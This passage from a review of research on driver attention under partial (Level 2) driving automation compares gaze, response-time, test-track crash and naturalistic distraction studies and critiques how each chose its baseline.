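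The high workload may also be specific to the task. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that using imperfect automation in a simulator lowered mental and physical demands, although people found automated speed control more frustrating than manual control. Greenlee's experiments are good evidence that people can't keep up close, constant inspection for 40 minutes, but weaker evidence that overload is what wears down a driver who waits an hour on an empty motorway for a single failure.

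### Where supervising drivers look

Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, compared gaze in manual and Level 2 driving in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Sixty people each drove a three-lane motorway twice, once manually and once with automation, for about 20 minutes each. In the automated drive, the car steered for 30 seconds with the road in view. Then, for three of the four groups, the researchers covered the road scene for 90 seconds with light fog, an opaque grey screen, or the same screen with quiz questions on it. The view then cleared, a tone warned that the automation was uncertain, and the car ahead made a manoeuvre, which was hard braking in two of the six events.

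In the first 30 seconds, when all drivers could see the road, they spread their gaze more widely horizontally with automation than without it (standard deviation 8.35° versus 6.92°). Vertical spread did not differ. In the three seconds after the tone sounded, drivers distributed their gaze the same way in both modes, regardless of what they had been able to see before.

A wide gaze does not by itself show that Level 2 drivers monitor less, because gaze spread cannot distinguish careful scanning from idle looking about. Goncalves, Louw and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern*, cite earlier work in which people freed from steering looked around more for hazards at the sides. In Louw and Merat's experiment, however, drivers facing a blank grey screen spread their gaze horizontally about as widely as drivers who could see the traffic.

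Goncalves and colleagues used the same simulator and got a different result. Their 29 participants made 12 lane changes in each of three drives. In one drive they drove manually, in another they took over from a Level 2 system to change lane, and in the third they only moved the indicator lever and the car changed lane by itself. The horizontal spread of gaze did not differ significantly between the drives. The share of looks at the road centre was about 60% in manual driving and 53% with the most automated system. The share with the Level 2 system did not differ significantly from either.

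That does not establish that drivers look at the road equally in both modes. The reported statistics imply that the comparison of horizontal spread included only 17 of the 29 drivers, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Averaging over a whole lane change also hid the fact that drivers looked at the road centre less under automation while the lane ahead was empty. When a slow vehicle moved in front of them, their gaze became much the same in all three drives, because everyone had to decide whether to overtake. Louw and Merat took their measurement during quiet driving, when a difference is most likely to appear. An experiment with an event every minute or two repeatedly draws drivers' attention back to the road, and may make supervision look better than it would on an uneventful trip.

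In the lane-change experiment, the vertical spread of drivers' gaze was highest at Level 2 around the lane changes, because they looked down at the instrument cluster to check whether the automation was on.

The instructions may matter even more. Goncalves and colleagues told participants that they did not need to monitor the environment during the automated drives. Louw and Merat told theirs to monitor the road and decide whether to intervene if the uncertainty alert appeared, which suggests that a warning would come. Both teams called their system Level 2, and it steered and controlled speed as a Level 2 car does, but the participants' role was closer to that of a Level 3 driver. Owners could look at the road more than these volunteers did if they know the car may fail silently, or less if they have stopped believing it will fail.

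The experiments also differ in whether drivers have something else to look at. In the Leeds experiments, only the group with quiz questions on the screen had a competing task. In his doctoral thesis, Solís-Marcos (2018) gave drivers a task that required looking and touching, but on a real road. With Level 2 on, drivers tended to look less at the road and more at the dashboard. Only those who had experience with automation, or who thought the system robust, looked more at the added task. Experiments that recruit newcomers and give them no added task would miss that effect. The thesis also included a simulator experiment, but it measured brain responses to sounds.

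In simulators, drivers seem to watch the road less closely when it is quiet and they believe they will get a warning, and they watch more closely again when something happens. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, an experiment on warnings in hands-on Level 2 cars, cites "clear evidence" in its introduction that hands-off Level 2 disrupts drivers' eye movements, but the simulator results are less uniform than that.

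### Cruise control and mental arithmetic

Adaptive cruise control is a useful comparison because the driver still steers. On its own it is Level 1, so results for it do not describe Level 2. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) had 29 people drive the same simulated route six times, for about eight minutes each. The traffic had three levels of complexity, and the hardest included roadworks. In half the drives, a voice dictated sums such as 83 + 42. Participants could switch cruise control on and off as they liked, and the researchers analysed about five minutes of motorway driving from each drive.

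With cruise control on, drivers looked at the road centre more (75.8% of the time compared with 71.9%), and their gaze was narrower both horizontally and vertically. Louw and Merat found the opposite at Level 2. Halin and colleagues suggest that steering kept drivers' eyes on the road. That fits the idea that steering and looking form a loop that maintains attention, and that Level 2 removes this loop. However, drivers chose when to use cruise control, so they may have switched it on where there was less to look at beside the road.

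| Experiment | Automation | Drivers' instructions | Horizontal gaze spread compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louw and Merat | Level 2 | Monitor the road if an alert appears | Wider: 8.35° against 6.92° |
| Goncalves and colleagues | Level 2 | No need to monitor | No significant difference |
| Halin and colleagues | Level 1 | Follow the route and the traffic rules | Narrower: 7.3° against 8.7° |

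Over whole drives, people doing mental arithmetic looked at the road centre slightly less, 73.3% of the time compared with 76.1% without it. Earlier researchers had found instead that people who are thinking hard tend to stare ahead. When Halin and colleagues separated the seconds of calculation from the gaps between sums, they found that gaze did narrow during the calculations. It widened in the gaps, perhaps because drivers were catching up on what they had missed. A driver-monitoring camera that averages over several minutes could therefore miss or misread mental distraction. Heavier traffic increased only the vertical spread of gaze. These results come from drivers who were still steering, and the same sums might affect a Level 2 supervisor differently.

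### When the automation misses something

Because pressing a button is different from avoiding a crash, Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers respond with the real controls. Each made four drives through a simulated town at 30 mph, by day and after dark, manually and with hands-off Level 2. The researchers told them that the system could not detect any hazard and that they had to watch the road at all times, so here the instructions did match Level 2. In every drive, a pedestrian stepped out from the left, another stepped out from the right, and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. In three other events, the pedestrian or car approached in the same way but stopped in time.

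When driving manually, most people acted before the potential hazard became real, but with automation they more often waited until it had. Each person drove in both modes, and the researchers balanced the order, so the automated condition very probably caused the delay. Lapsed attention is only one possible reason. Braking switched the system off, and the researchers had asked participants to keep it on as much as possible. A manual driver can simply ease off the accelerator when a pedestrian nears the kerb, but these participants had to decide whether the pedestrian was a good enough reason to disengage the system. Owners of real Level 2 cars face a similar choice.

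Lee and colleagues also cite a recent experiment by Hussain and others in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. The fka project found no such delay, but its hands-off systems monitored the driver's gaze. Reactions also depend on how noticeable the failure is. In the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, people responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react to an automation failure when their own car was moving slowly. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, gave drivers a visual non-driving task before a silent failure and found that it changed how they responded and where they looked.

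Nearly all participants in these experiments were using the automation for the first time, and drivers may supervise less closely over weeks as they learn that the system usually works. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* partly tested this by having people repeat a simulated Level 2 drive five times, with a system failure in the last one. Participants looked away from the road around 20% of the time throughout, although individual glances away tended to get longer over the first four drives. In the fifth, they were again about as long as in the second. Five simulated drives are still few compared with a year of uneventful commuting. The participants also knew that a crash could not hurt them and that researchers were recording their eye movements.

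## Instructed drives in real Level 2 cars

Several teams have had people drive production cars on ordinary motorways, where a crash would have real consequences, and told them when to switch the automation on. Because the researchers choose when it is on, the manual and automated stretches cover the same roads in similar traffic, and drivers cannot use the automation only on easy stretches.

Most of these experiments use the detection response task, in which drivers press a button when they notice a signal. Drivers usually respond slightly later at Level 2 than in manual driving.

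### Newcomers and Tesla owners near Amsterdam

Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, tested 16 people in a Tesla Model S in March 2017. Eight had never used driving automation, and eight were experienced Autopilot users recruited mainly through an owners' forum. Each person drove on two roads, both manually and with Autopilot (first-generation hardware, software version 8.0). One road was the busy Amsterdam ring, where traffic often changes lanes at the slip roads. The other was a straight, quiet stretch of the A6, where participants mostly ended up behind a lorry at about 85 km/h. In each condition they responded to tones for five minutes and were told to keep their attention on the road.

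Drivers responded 38 milliseconds later on average with Autopilot on. The delay was 64 milliseconds on the ring and 13 on the A6. According to the ISO standard for the task, manual driving delays responses by about 52 milliseconds compared with not driving, so supervising Autopilot on the ring added a further delay of about the same size. Drivers did not miss significantly more tones with Autopilot on. The team excluded tones that sounded during lane changes, because changing lanes alone delayed responses by about a quarter of a second.

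In the questionnaires, however, experienced users rated their workload 23 percentage points lower with Autopilot than without it, while newcomers rated the two about the same. Yet on the ring, the experienced users too pressed the button later with Autopilot on (548 milliseconds compared with 491). Stapel and colleagues concluded that such drivers underestimate how much attention supervising takes, and may believe they have more capacity for other tasks than they do.

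This conclusion rests on few people. Only six experienced users had usable response times, and on the A6 they responded slightly faster with Autopilot than without it. The team also notes that workload ratings from members of an owners' forum may have reflected their general satisfaction with the car.

Workload ratings vary widely across the other road drives that Stapel and colleagues review. Banks and Stanton found in 2016 that drivers rated their workload at 42% in a prototype Level 2 car and 27% in manual driving, but these drivers also had to make lane manoeuvres and answer interview questions. Heikoop and others recorded an average of only 19% from professional drivers using a Tesla to follow another car. The extra demands on Banks and Stanton's drivers probably explain much of the difference.

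### Six weeks of practice in Utah

Researchers at the University of Utah ran larger experiments on two interstate highways near Salt Lake City. I-15 is straight and busy, while I-80 winds through mountains and carries less traffic. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared manual and Level 2 driving in 71 drivers new to Level 2, using four cars (2018 and 2019 models). Each run lasted about 20 minutes. Heart rate, RMSSD (a measure of the variation between heartbeats) and response time did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving. Drivers responded more slowly at Level 2 in seven of the eight combinations of car and age group, but the average delay was only about 14 milliseconds. The team later used the same recordings to test how consistent the measures are.

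The team also calculated Bayes factors to compare how well statistical models with and without automation accounted for the data. These were between 0.0002 and 0.0004, favouring the model without automation by a factor of at least 2,500. Lohani and colleagues called this extreme evidence of no difference. However, the model with automation also allowed its effect to vary by car, age group and every combination of the two, and Bayes factors penalise models for terms that barely improve the fit. The result is evidence against that whole set of effects, but weaker evidence against a small delay that is the same for everyone.

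*Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the American motoring charity that commissioned the work, appears to cover the same drives but reaches a different conclusion. It describes the same number of participants with the same average ages. It reports slower responses, more misses and lower alpha power in the brain recordings at Level 2, and interprets all three as signs that drivers paid more attention to the road. According to Lohani and colleagues, a companion paper by McDonnell and others found no significant difference in alpha power. Because the two analyses differ, any effect on alpha power is probably small.

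All these drivers were newcomers. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) studied what changes with practice in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, testing 30 people before and after at least six weeks of daily driving in a Level 2 car. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) give the detailed results in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. Participants commuted in the car between the two test days, while cameras recorded how they used it. The cars were 2017 and 2018 models: two Teslas, a Volvo, a Nissan and, for one driver, a Cadillac.

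| Road and session | Manual | Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight), before practice | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| I-15 (straight), after practice | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| I-80 (winding), before practice | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| I-80 (winding), after practice | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Across all the drives, participants responded to the buzzes about 40 milliseconds later at Level 2 than in manual driving, and missed slightly more of them. Practice more than halved the delay on the straight road but made little difference on the winding one. Neither theta nor alpha power differed between manual and Level 2 driving. The recordings could detect large changes in alpha power, which was about four times as high when participants closed their eyes in the parked car as when they were driving.

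Strayer and colleagues found a clear statistical effect on response time and Lohani and colleagues did not, perhaps partly because the two teams analysed their data differently. Lohani's team first averaged each driver's responses. Strayer's team analysed tens of thousands of individual responses with a model that allowed drivers to differ in their overall speed, but not in how much the automation slowed them down. Such a model tends to overstate certainty about drivers in general, so although the 40-millisecond delay is a reasonable estimate for these 30 people, it is less certain for other drivers than the reported significance suggests.

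The effect of practice is also hard to interpret. Strayer and colleagues describe the faster responses on the straight road both as lower workload and as less attention to driving. Drivers may respond to the button faster because they have learned where the system struggles and can supervise it with less effort while still noticing everything important, or because they have stopped checking the system.

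### Why drivers press the button later

Strayer and colleagues took slower responses as a sign that drivers were paying more attention to the road, and Stapel and colleagues similarly took them as a sign of greater mental effort. Slower responses could also mean the opposite, that the driver has disengaged.

Biondi and colleagues studied vigilance on the road by comparing response times over eight consecutive periods in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Performance declined more over time at Level 2 than in manual driving. They interpreted this as a greater loss of vigilance and favoured disengagement as the explanation. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attributed the differences between cars to the design of their displays and controls.

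McDonnell and Strayer also co-wrote that paper, so the same researchers have interpreted slower responses as a sign of attention in one study and of declining vigilance in another. Both interpretations could be right, since a delay present from the start could come from effort, while one that grows during the drive could come from disengagement.

| Study | Responses at Level 2 compared with manual | Researchers' interpretation |
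|---|---|---|
| Stapel and colleagues | 38 ms slower, mainly in busy traffic | Supervising takes more effort |
| Lohani and colleagues | About 14 ms slower, not significant | No difference in demand |
| Strayer and colleagues | About 40 ms slower | More attention to the road, less so after practice |
| Biondi and colleagues | Greater decline during the drive | Greater loss of vigilance |

Heart measures could help decide between the two interpretations, because effort should raise heart rate and lower RMSSD, while boredom should do the opposite. Lohani and colleagues found no change in either measure, which supports neither interpretation. But they measured changes relative to the first two minutes of each run. If the automation was already on then, this method would have removed any effect present from the start. Stapel and colleagues also found no effect on heart rate, but their finger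 sensor sometimes failed when drivers changed their grip on the wheel.

Comparing roads with different amounts of traffic also helps test whether effort or boredom slows drivers' responses, because effort should slow them most in heavy traffic and boredom on an empty road. In the Dutch drives, Autopilot delayed responses more on the busy ring, as expected if effort is the cause, although the difference between the roads fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Drivers did not report being sleepier with Autopilot on. The Utah results after practice also fit the effort explanation, since the delay remained on the more demanding I-80 but shrank on the I-15.

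Disengagement should also take time to develop. Stapel and colleagues found no slowing over their short test periods, and Lohani and colleagues found that time made no significant difference in runs of about 20 minutes, but Biondi and colleagues found a greater decline at Level 2.

The effort account therefore fits the evidence better for the first minutes of supervising a car in real traffic, though boredom may still take over on a longer or quieter drive. None of these studies directly measured whether drivers noticed more of what was happening on the road, so the claim that supervising drivers pay more attention to it rests on their slower responses to something else. The eye tracker in the Dutch experiment failed for all but two participants.

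A better experiment would add harmless events, such as a car ahead braking gently, and measure how quickly drivers notice them while responding to the tones. If drivers at Level 2 responded to the tones more slowly but noticed the braking at least as early as in manual driving, they would be concentrating on the road. If they were slower at both, they would probably be disengaged. Repeating the test after several weeks would show whether practised drivers supervise more efficiently or simply pay less attention to supervising.

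The delays are too short to matter much for safety, because a car at 110 km/h travels only about 1.2 metres in 40 milliseconds. They are useful mainly as evidence of how much spare capacity drivers have.

### Billboards and touchscreens

Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, used a simulator to examine what drivers look at when the car does the steering. Unlike the road studies, theirs measured what drivers remembered seeing. Twenty-seven students and university staff each drove for about ten minutes manually and ten minutes at Level 2 on a straight road with no vehicles ahead. In each drive they passed ten billboards, each with the logo of a well-known brand. Afterwards, in a surprise memory test, they looked at 35 logos and indicated which ones they had passed.

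| Measure | Manual | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Total time spent looking at billboards | 3.2 s | 6.3 s |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Recognised, among those looked at | 51% | just over 70% |

The supervising drivers recognised a larger share of the billboards they looked at, which suggests they were taking in what they saw. Eddine and colleagues concluded that automation leads drivers to process irrelevant roadside objects, which could delay their return to driving when something goes wrong.

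The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Looks at billboards also lasted longer on average at Level 2 (285 milliseconds compared with 233), which may be enough to explain the better memory. Nothing went wrong in either drive, so the researchers could not measure whether looking at billboards delayed drivers' reactions. The road ahead was empty, so drivers could look at a logo with little risk, and they might have looked less in traffic.

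Billboards also account for only a small part of the time drivers spent looking away. Drivers looked at the road or the mirrors 65% of the time in manual driving and 42% of the time at Level 2. Each billboard was visible for half a kilometre, or about 18 seconds, so ten were in view for about three minutes in total. Drivers looked at them for six seconds of that time.

Participants rated the mental demand of the Level 2 drive at about 10 on a scale that goes up to 21, compared with 19 for the manual drive. The manual rating is surprisingly high for an empty, straight road. On real motorways, by contrast, newcomers reported little difference between Level 2 and manual driving. Holding a simulated car in its lane without feeling its movements may be tiring, in which case automation would relieve participants of a difficulty that drivers of real cars do not have.

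In *The Distraction Potential of Driving a Partially Automated Vehicle* (2025), Biondi, Sahoo and Jajo had people drive a Tesla through a construction zone on a real road, manually and at Level 2 with Autopilot. Cognitive workload did not differ between the two modes, or between the construction zone and the road before and after it. But drivers looked at the touchscreen more often at Level 2 before the construction zone, and continued to do so inside it. They did not spend more time looking at the road ahead when they entered the zone, although Level 2 systems handle temporary lanes badly.

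Some of these glances may have been part of supervising the car. In several Tesla models, the touchscreen is the only display and shows the speed and whether Autopilot is on, so a driver checking the system would look away from the road just as one choosing music would. Even so, drivers needed to pay more attention to the road in the construction zone and did not. Because their workload did not change, a study measuring only workload would have missed the change in where they looked.

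### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

On a test track, researchers can use soft targets to put obstacles in front of drivers, which they cannot do on a public motorway. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, analyses in detail one such experiment, which Victor and colleagues had published in 2018. The 76 participants had to supervise a Wizard of Oz Volvo, whose hidden driver steered and controlled the speed almost perfectly. After they had followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, it changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, either a car-shaped balloon or a bag of rubbish. The participants' own car did nothing to avoid the obstacle.

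About 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Earlier in the drive, Victor and colleagues recorded looks away from the road of up to 40 seconds when the car gave no reminders. But when the obstacle appeared, drivers were generally looking at the road, including those who crashed. All but one driver showed surprise. Some who crashed started steering too late, and others never put their hands on the wheel.

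Inattentional blindness is an unlikely explanation for most of the crashes, since the surprised faces suggest that these drivers had noticed the obstacle. In interviews afterwards, the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid it. Those who avoided it had been unsure whether the car would react or had assumed it would not. The drivers who crashed may have wanted to blame the car, but their answers fit the finding that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and that high-trust drivers generally steered later than the others.

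This is a serious problem for measuring attention. Percent road centre would have been high for these drivers in the last seconds before impact, and a camera system that checked whether they were facing forward would not have warned them. Gaze shows whether a driver is in a position to see a hazard, but not whether the driver expects to have to respond to it.

Drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel started to steer no earlier than the others. Pipkorn contrasts this with an experiment by Llaneras and others, in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to grasp the wheel or reactivate the system. That requirement did help when the car drifted out of its lane. Holding the wheel may make it easier to notice or fix a steering fault, but it does not correct a driver's belief that the car will brake for an obstacle.

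This result is consistent with the German project by fka, in which drivers using hands-off systems with gaze monitoring intervened no more slowly. Neither finding rules out a benefit from keeping hands on the wheel, and drivers on the test track only had to rest theirs there. The Swedish crashes also suggest that gaze monitoring can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without changing what the driver expects the car to do.

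In a later experiment, Pipkorn used the same obstacle scenario but had participants act as Level 3 users. They could do other things for 30 minutes until the car gave a take-over request. Some received it 18 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle, and others 9 seconds before. The vehicle in front moved aside only when about three seconds remained, so drivers had 15 or 6 seconds to take control before they could see the obstacle. Nobody crashed, and drivers who received the early request often began to brake before the obstacle came into view.

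In another test-track experiment, 17 participants played a game while the car drove, and then had to steer through simulated roadworks. The take-over request came five to six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside. None of them hit a cone, although they had practised the manoeuvre. In the earlier experiment, some drivers hit an obstacle in front of them even though they had been supervising the road. How much drivers had looked at the road would therefore have poorly predicted who was ready.

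The take-over request warned drivers of danger and also made them switch the automation off, so they were already driving manually when the obstacle appeared and had no reason to expect the car to avoid it. Drivers in a comparison group, who used adaptive cruise control and steered themselves, received no request and also all avoided the obstacle. Steering continuously, or knowing that steering was their job, seems to have been enough for them to avoid it.

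The groups took part in separate experiments, and all the participants worked for Volvo Cars, so the difference in crash rates may not be the same among ordinary drivers. The Level 3 result also depends on the car giving the takeover request early. The researchers knew that an obstacle was hidden by the vehicle ahead, but a real car's sensors might not detect it until that vehicle had moved aside, when only about three seconds remained.

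## Observation of Level 2 in everyday driving

In naturalistic studies, researchers film drivers for weeks of ordinary driving, and the drivers decide when to switch the automation on. Most of these studies found more distraction with Level 2 on, but two found little or no increase. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers chose different samples of manual driving for comparison.

### Longer looks away in Teslas

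Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, drivers spent 74% of the time looking at the forward road and 13% looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and the longest total time they looked away within one cluster of glances also increased. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take an occasional very long look, which an average such as percent road centre can easily hide. A week is too short to show how drivers behave once they are used to the car.

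In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on a motorway in non-critical situations. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than without it. Drivers looked most often and longest at their lap or the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those glances lasted more than 2 seconds. They made fewer driving-related glances away from the forward road, such as mirror checks. Their glances at the forward road were about equally long in both modes, so they did not compensate for the long glances away by watching the road for longer in between.

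These occasions are not typical of a whole trip. A driver who switches Autopilot off may be about to change lanes or leave the motorway, which requires checking the mirrors. Some of the difference in mirror checks may therefore come from the manoeuvre.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, the same team examined when the change begins by recording 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic. The owners looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more often immediately after switching Autopilot on, and the share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The monotony of supervising can hardly explain so quick a change, because it would wear down attention gradually. The owners seem to have decided to do something else, either because the car was now steering or because they had switched Autopilot on for that purpose.

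### A month in a borrowed Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel. Volvo dealers updated its software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after an update that kept the steering assistance on through more stretches of road, and group C drove after another that made the hands-off warnings more insistent.

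The researchers measured how often drivers did something that needed their hands and usually their eyes, such as holding or using a phone, pressing buttons on the dashboard or steering wheel, eating, grooming or reaching for things. They counted only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
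|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B seem to have been careful at first and then relaxed, which Reagan and colleagues attribute to growing trust. But these groups used the system very little. In the last two weeks, group B drove with Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total, so the 24.7% is about nine minutes among ten people. Nearly all of that time was spent on things like eating and grooming, so one or two meals could account for much of the increase.

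The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, took part in the study. Its summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this is true only of the second fortnight. Weighting the two periods by hours driven gives whole-month figures of 10.7% with Pilot Assist and 14.3% without it for group A, and 10.9% and 11.6% for group B.

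Most of the evidence comes from Group C. In the first two weeks, its drivers' odds of doing such a task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.58). In the last two weeks the ratio was 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59), so there may have been no difference. The raw percentages for Pilot Assist and manual driving, however, are almost as far apart in the second period as in the first. The statistical model adjusted for who was driving, so part of the raw gap probably comes from people who multitask a lot and also use Pilot Assist a lot.

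The figure of about a third of the time also overstates how much group C looked away. The most common of these behaviours was holding a phone, which took up 9.0% of the group's driving time, compared with 0.5% for manipulating one. The researchers coded what drivers did with their hands and did not measure gaze.

The software updates alone cannot explain the differences between the groups. Researchers recruited group C by a different rule, based on weekly motorway mileage. They also stressed the system's benefits when training these drivers, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits.

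### The 120-driver study and later analyses of it

The largest early study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), conducted for NHTSA, found no clear increase in distraction. The researchers lent cars to 120 people around Washington, DC, for four weeks each, between September 2016 and December 2017. They used two each of the 2017 Audi Q7, 2015 Infiniti Q50, 2016 Mercedes E350, 2015 Tesla Model S and 2016 Volvo XC90. Participants drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed control automated.

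The researchers sampled 15-second clips and noted whether the driver did anything besides driving. Drivers did so in 60% of clips with both features on, 62% with one on, and 66% with both available but off. These differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and they are in the opposite direction from what one would expect if automation encouraged distraction. In the clips where drivers did something else, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both features on and 11.7% with both off, but this difference was also not significant.

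The most common of these tasks was interacting with a passenger, followed by adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel, which can be part of supervising the car. Drivers could therefore have texted more at Level 2 without changing the total, if they also talked to passengers less. A clip also counted the same whether the driver spent one second on a task or all fifteen.

Klauer, Han and colleagues later reanalysed the same recordings in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*. They included only the 82 drivers who had used Level 2 for more than three hours, and separated high-risk tasks, such as texting, from low-risk ones, such as adjusting the radio. The high-risk tasks were those that researchers had linked to crashes in the SHRP 2 data. The team then compared drivers' first three hours of Level 2 use, the next five hours, and all later use.

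High-risk tasks became more common from one phase to the next when Level 2 was on, and less common when it was available but off. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.005). An average over the whole month would partly hide this difference, because it combines the early hours, when drivers were cautious, with the later ones.

The two opposite trends also suggest that drivers shifted some of their phone use to times when Level 2 was on. Drivers who used to text at any time but now wait until the automation is on would produce this pattern without texting more in total. Whether this makes driving safer depends on how well the system performs while they text. The rise is less likely to come only from heavy phone users staying in the sample longer, since that should also have raised phone use with Level 2 off.

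Car owners show a similar pattern. Virginia Tech, which ran the 120-driver study, also filmed 50 owners of cars with Level 2 assistance for a year. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* examined 148 clips of 19 of these owners and found that they spent more time looking away from the road with the assistance on than with it available but off. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four naturalistic datasets: one of drivers new to Level 2, two of experienced users, and one of cars without driving automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, with Level 2 on than with it available but off. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer than experienced users to do tasks on the dashboard screen or instrument panel.

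Several of these papers use the same recordings, so they are not fully independent evidence. The same 120 borrowers and 50 owners appear repeatedly, and the 2026 analysis may include some of them too.

### Why drivers switch the automation on

In the 120-driver study, people were less likely to activate the automation in heavy traffic, in rain or away from interstates. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, which covers 47 vehicles from a Virginia Tech study, also reports that drivers used Level 2 mostly on motorways, and at about the same times of day as they drove in general. Drivers are also more easily distracted on easy roads when driving manually, so comparing distraction with the automation on and off partly compares easy roads with hard ones.

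Suppose a one-hour commute has 40 easy minutes and 20 hard ones, ten in dense traffic and ten in roadworks without usable lane markings. The driver uses a phone for 15% of the easy time and 3% of the hard time, and automation makes no difference to this. The driver has Level 2 on for 30 of the easy minutes, and so uses the phone for 15% of the time at Level 2. The apparent effect of the automation depends entirely on the comparison:

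| Manual driving used for comparison | Phone use |
|---|---|
| All manual driving on the same trip (10 easy and 20 hard minutes) | 7% |
| Only where Level 2 was available (10 easy and 10 hard minutes) | 9% |
| The whole commute on a day without Level 2 (40 easy and 20 hard minutes) | 11% |

In the first comparison, the automation seems to double phone use even though it has no effect. Leaving out the roadworks helps, which is the reason for the "available but inactive" baseline. Russell and colleagues, for example, sampled manual clips only at speeds above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings, and adjusted for weather, traffic and type of area. But dense traffic at 50 mph still meets the criteria for availability, and drivers may have switched the system off there because the traffic needed their full attention.

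The published studies differ in how strictly they chose their baselines:

| Study | Manual driving used for comparison | More distraction at Level 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney | Other driving on the commute | Yes |
| Reagan and colleagues | Any manual motorway driving above 25 mph | Yes, at once or after two weeks |
| Russell and colleagues | Level 2 available but off | No |
| Klauer, Han and colleagues | Level 2 available but off, in matched clips | Yes for high-risk tasks, rising with experience |
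| Klauer, Dunn and colleagues | Level 2 available but off | Yes |

In some studies, the increase remains even with a stricter baseline, so road conditions that rule out Level 2 cannot fully explain it. Drivers also prefer to use Level 2 on easier roads, and this preference could still explain the whole increase.

Researchers can match the clips more closely, but matching can remove a real effect. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed both the 50 owners and the 120 borrowers. They matched each of the owners' Level 2 clips with a manual one from the same driver on the same day of the week, at a similar time and speed. In these clips, lapses of judgement, largely speeding, were less common with Level 2 on (11%) than with it available but off (17.5%). Among the borrowers, whose clips they did not match, speeding was more common with Level 2 on.

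The owners and borrowers may have been different kinds of people. Clips matched for speed are also a poor way to test whether automation makes people drive faster. Without matching for speed, Klauer, Han and colleagues found that 33 of the owners drove 2.7 mph faster on average with Level 2 on, and the borrowers 4.6 mph faster. Matching for time of day probably achieves little, because Safe-D found hardly any difference in when people used the systems.

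A better solution is to decide for the driver when to use the automation. The 30 Utah commuters had cameras in their cars during the six weeks of practice between their two button-pressing tests. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told them not to use the automation. The team then compared three kinds of motorway driving: with Level 2 on, by hand by choice, and by hand on an assigned manual day. The assistants who coded drivers' behaviour from the video covered the automation display with tape so that they would not know which kind of driving they were watching.

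Drivers texted more, did more tasks overall and showed more signs of tiredness with Level 2 on than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with the days when they were assigned to drive manually, they listened to the radio significantly more with Level 2 on, but no other behaviour increased significantly. For most behaviours, the assigned manual days fell between the other two conditions, as in the example. Drivers also used Level 2 less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. Easier driving conditions therefore probably explain much of the difference that an ordinary naturalistic study would have attributed to the automation.

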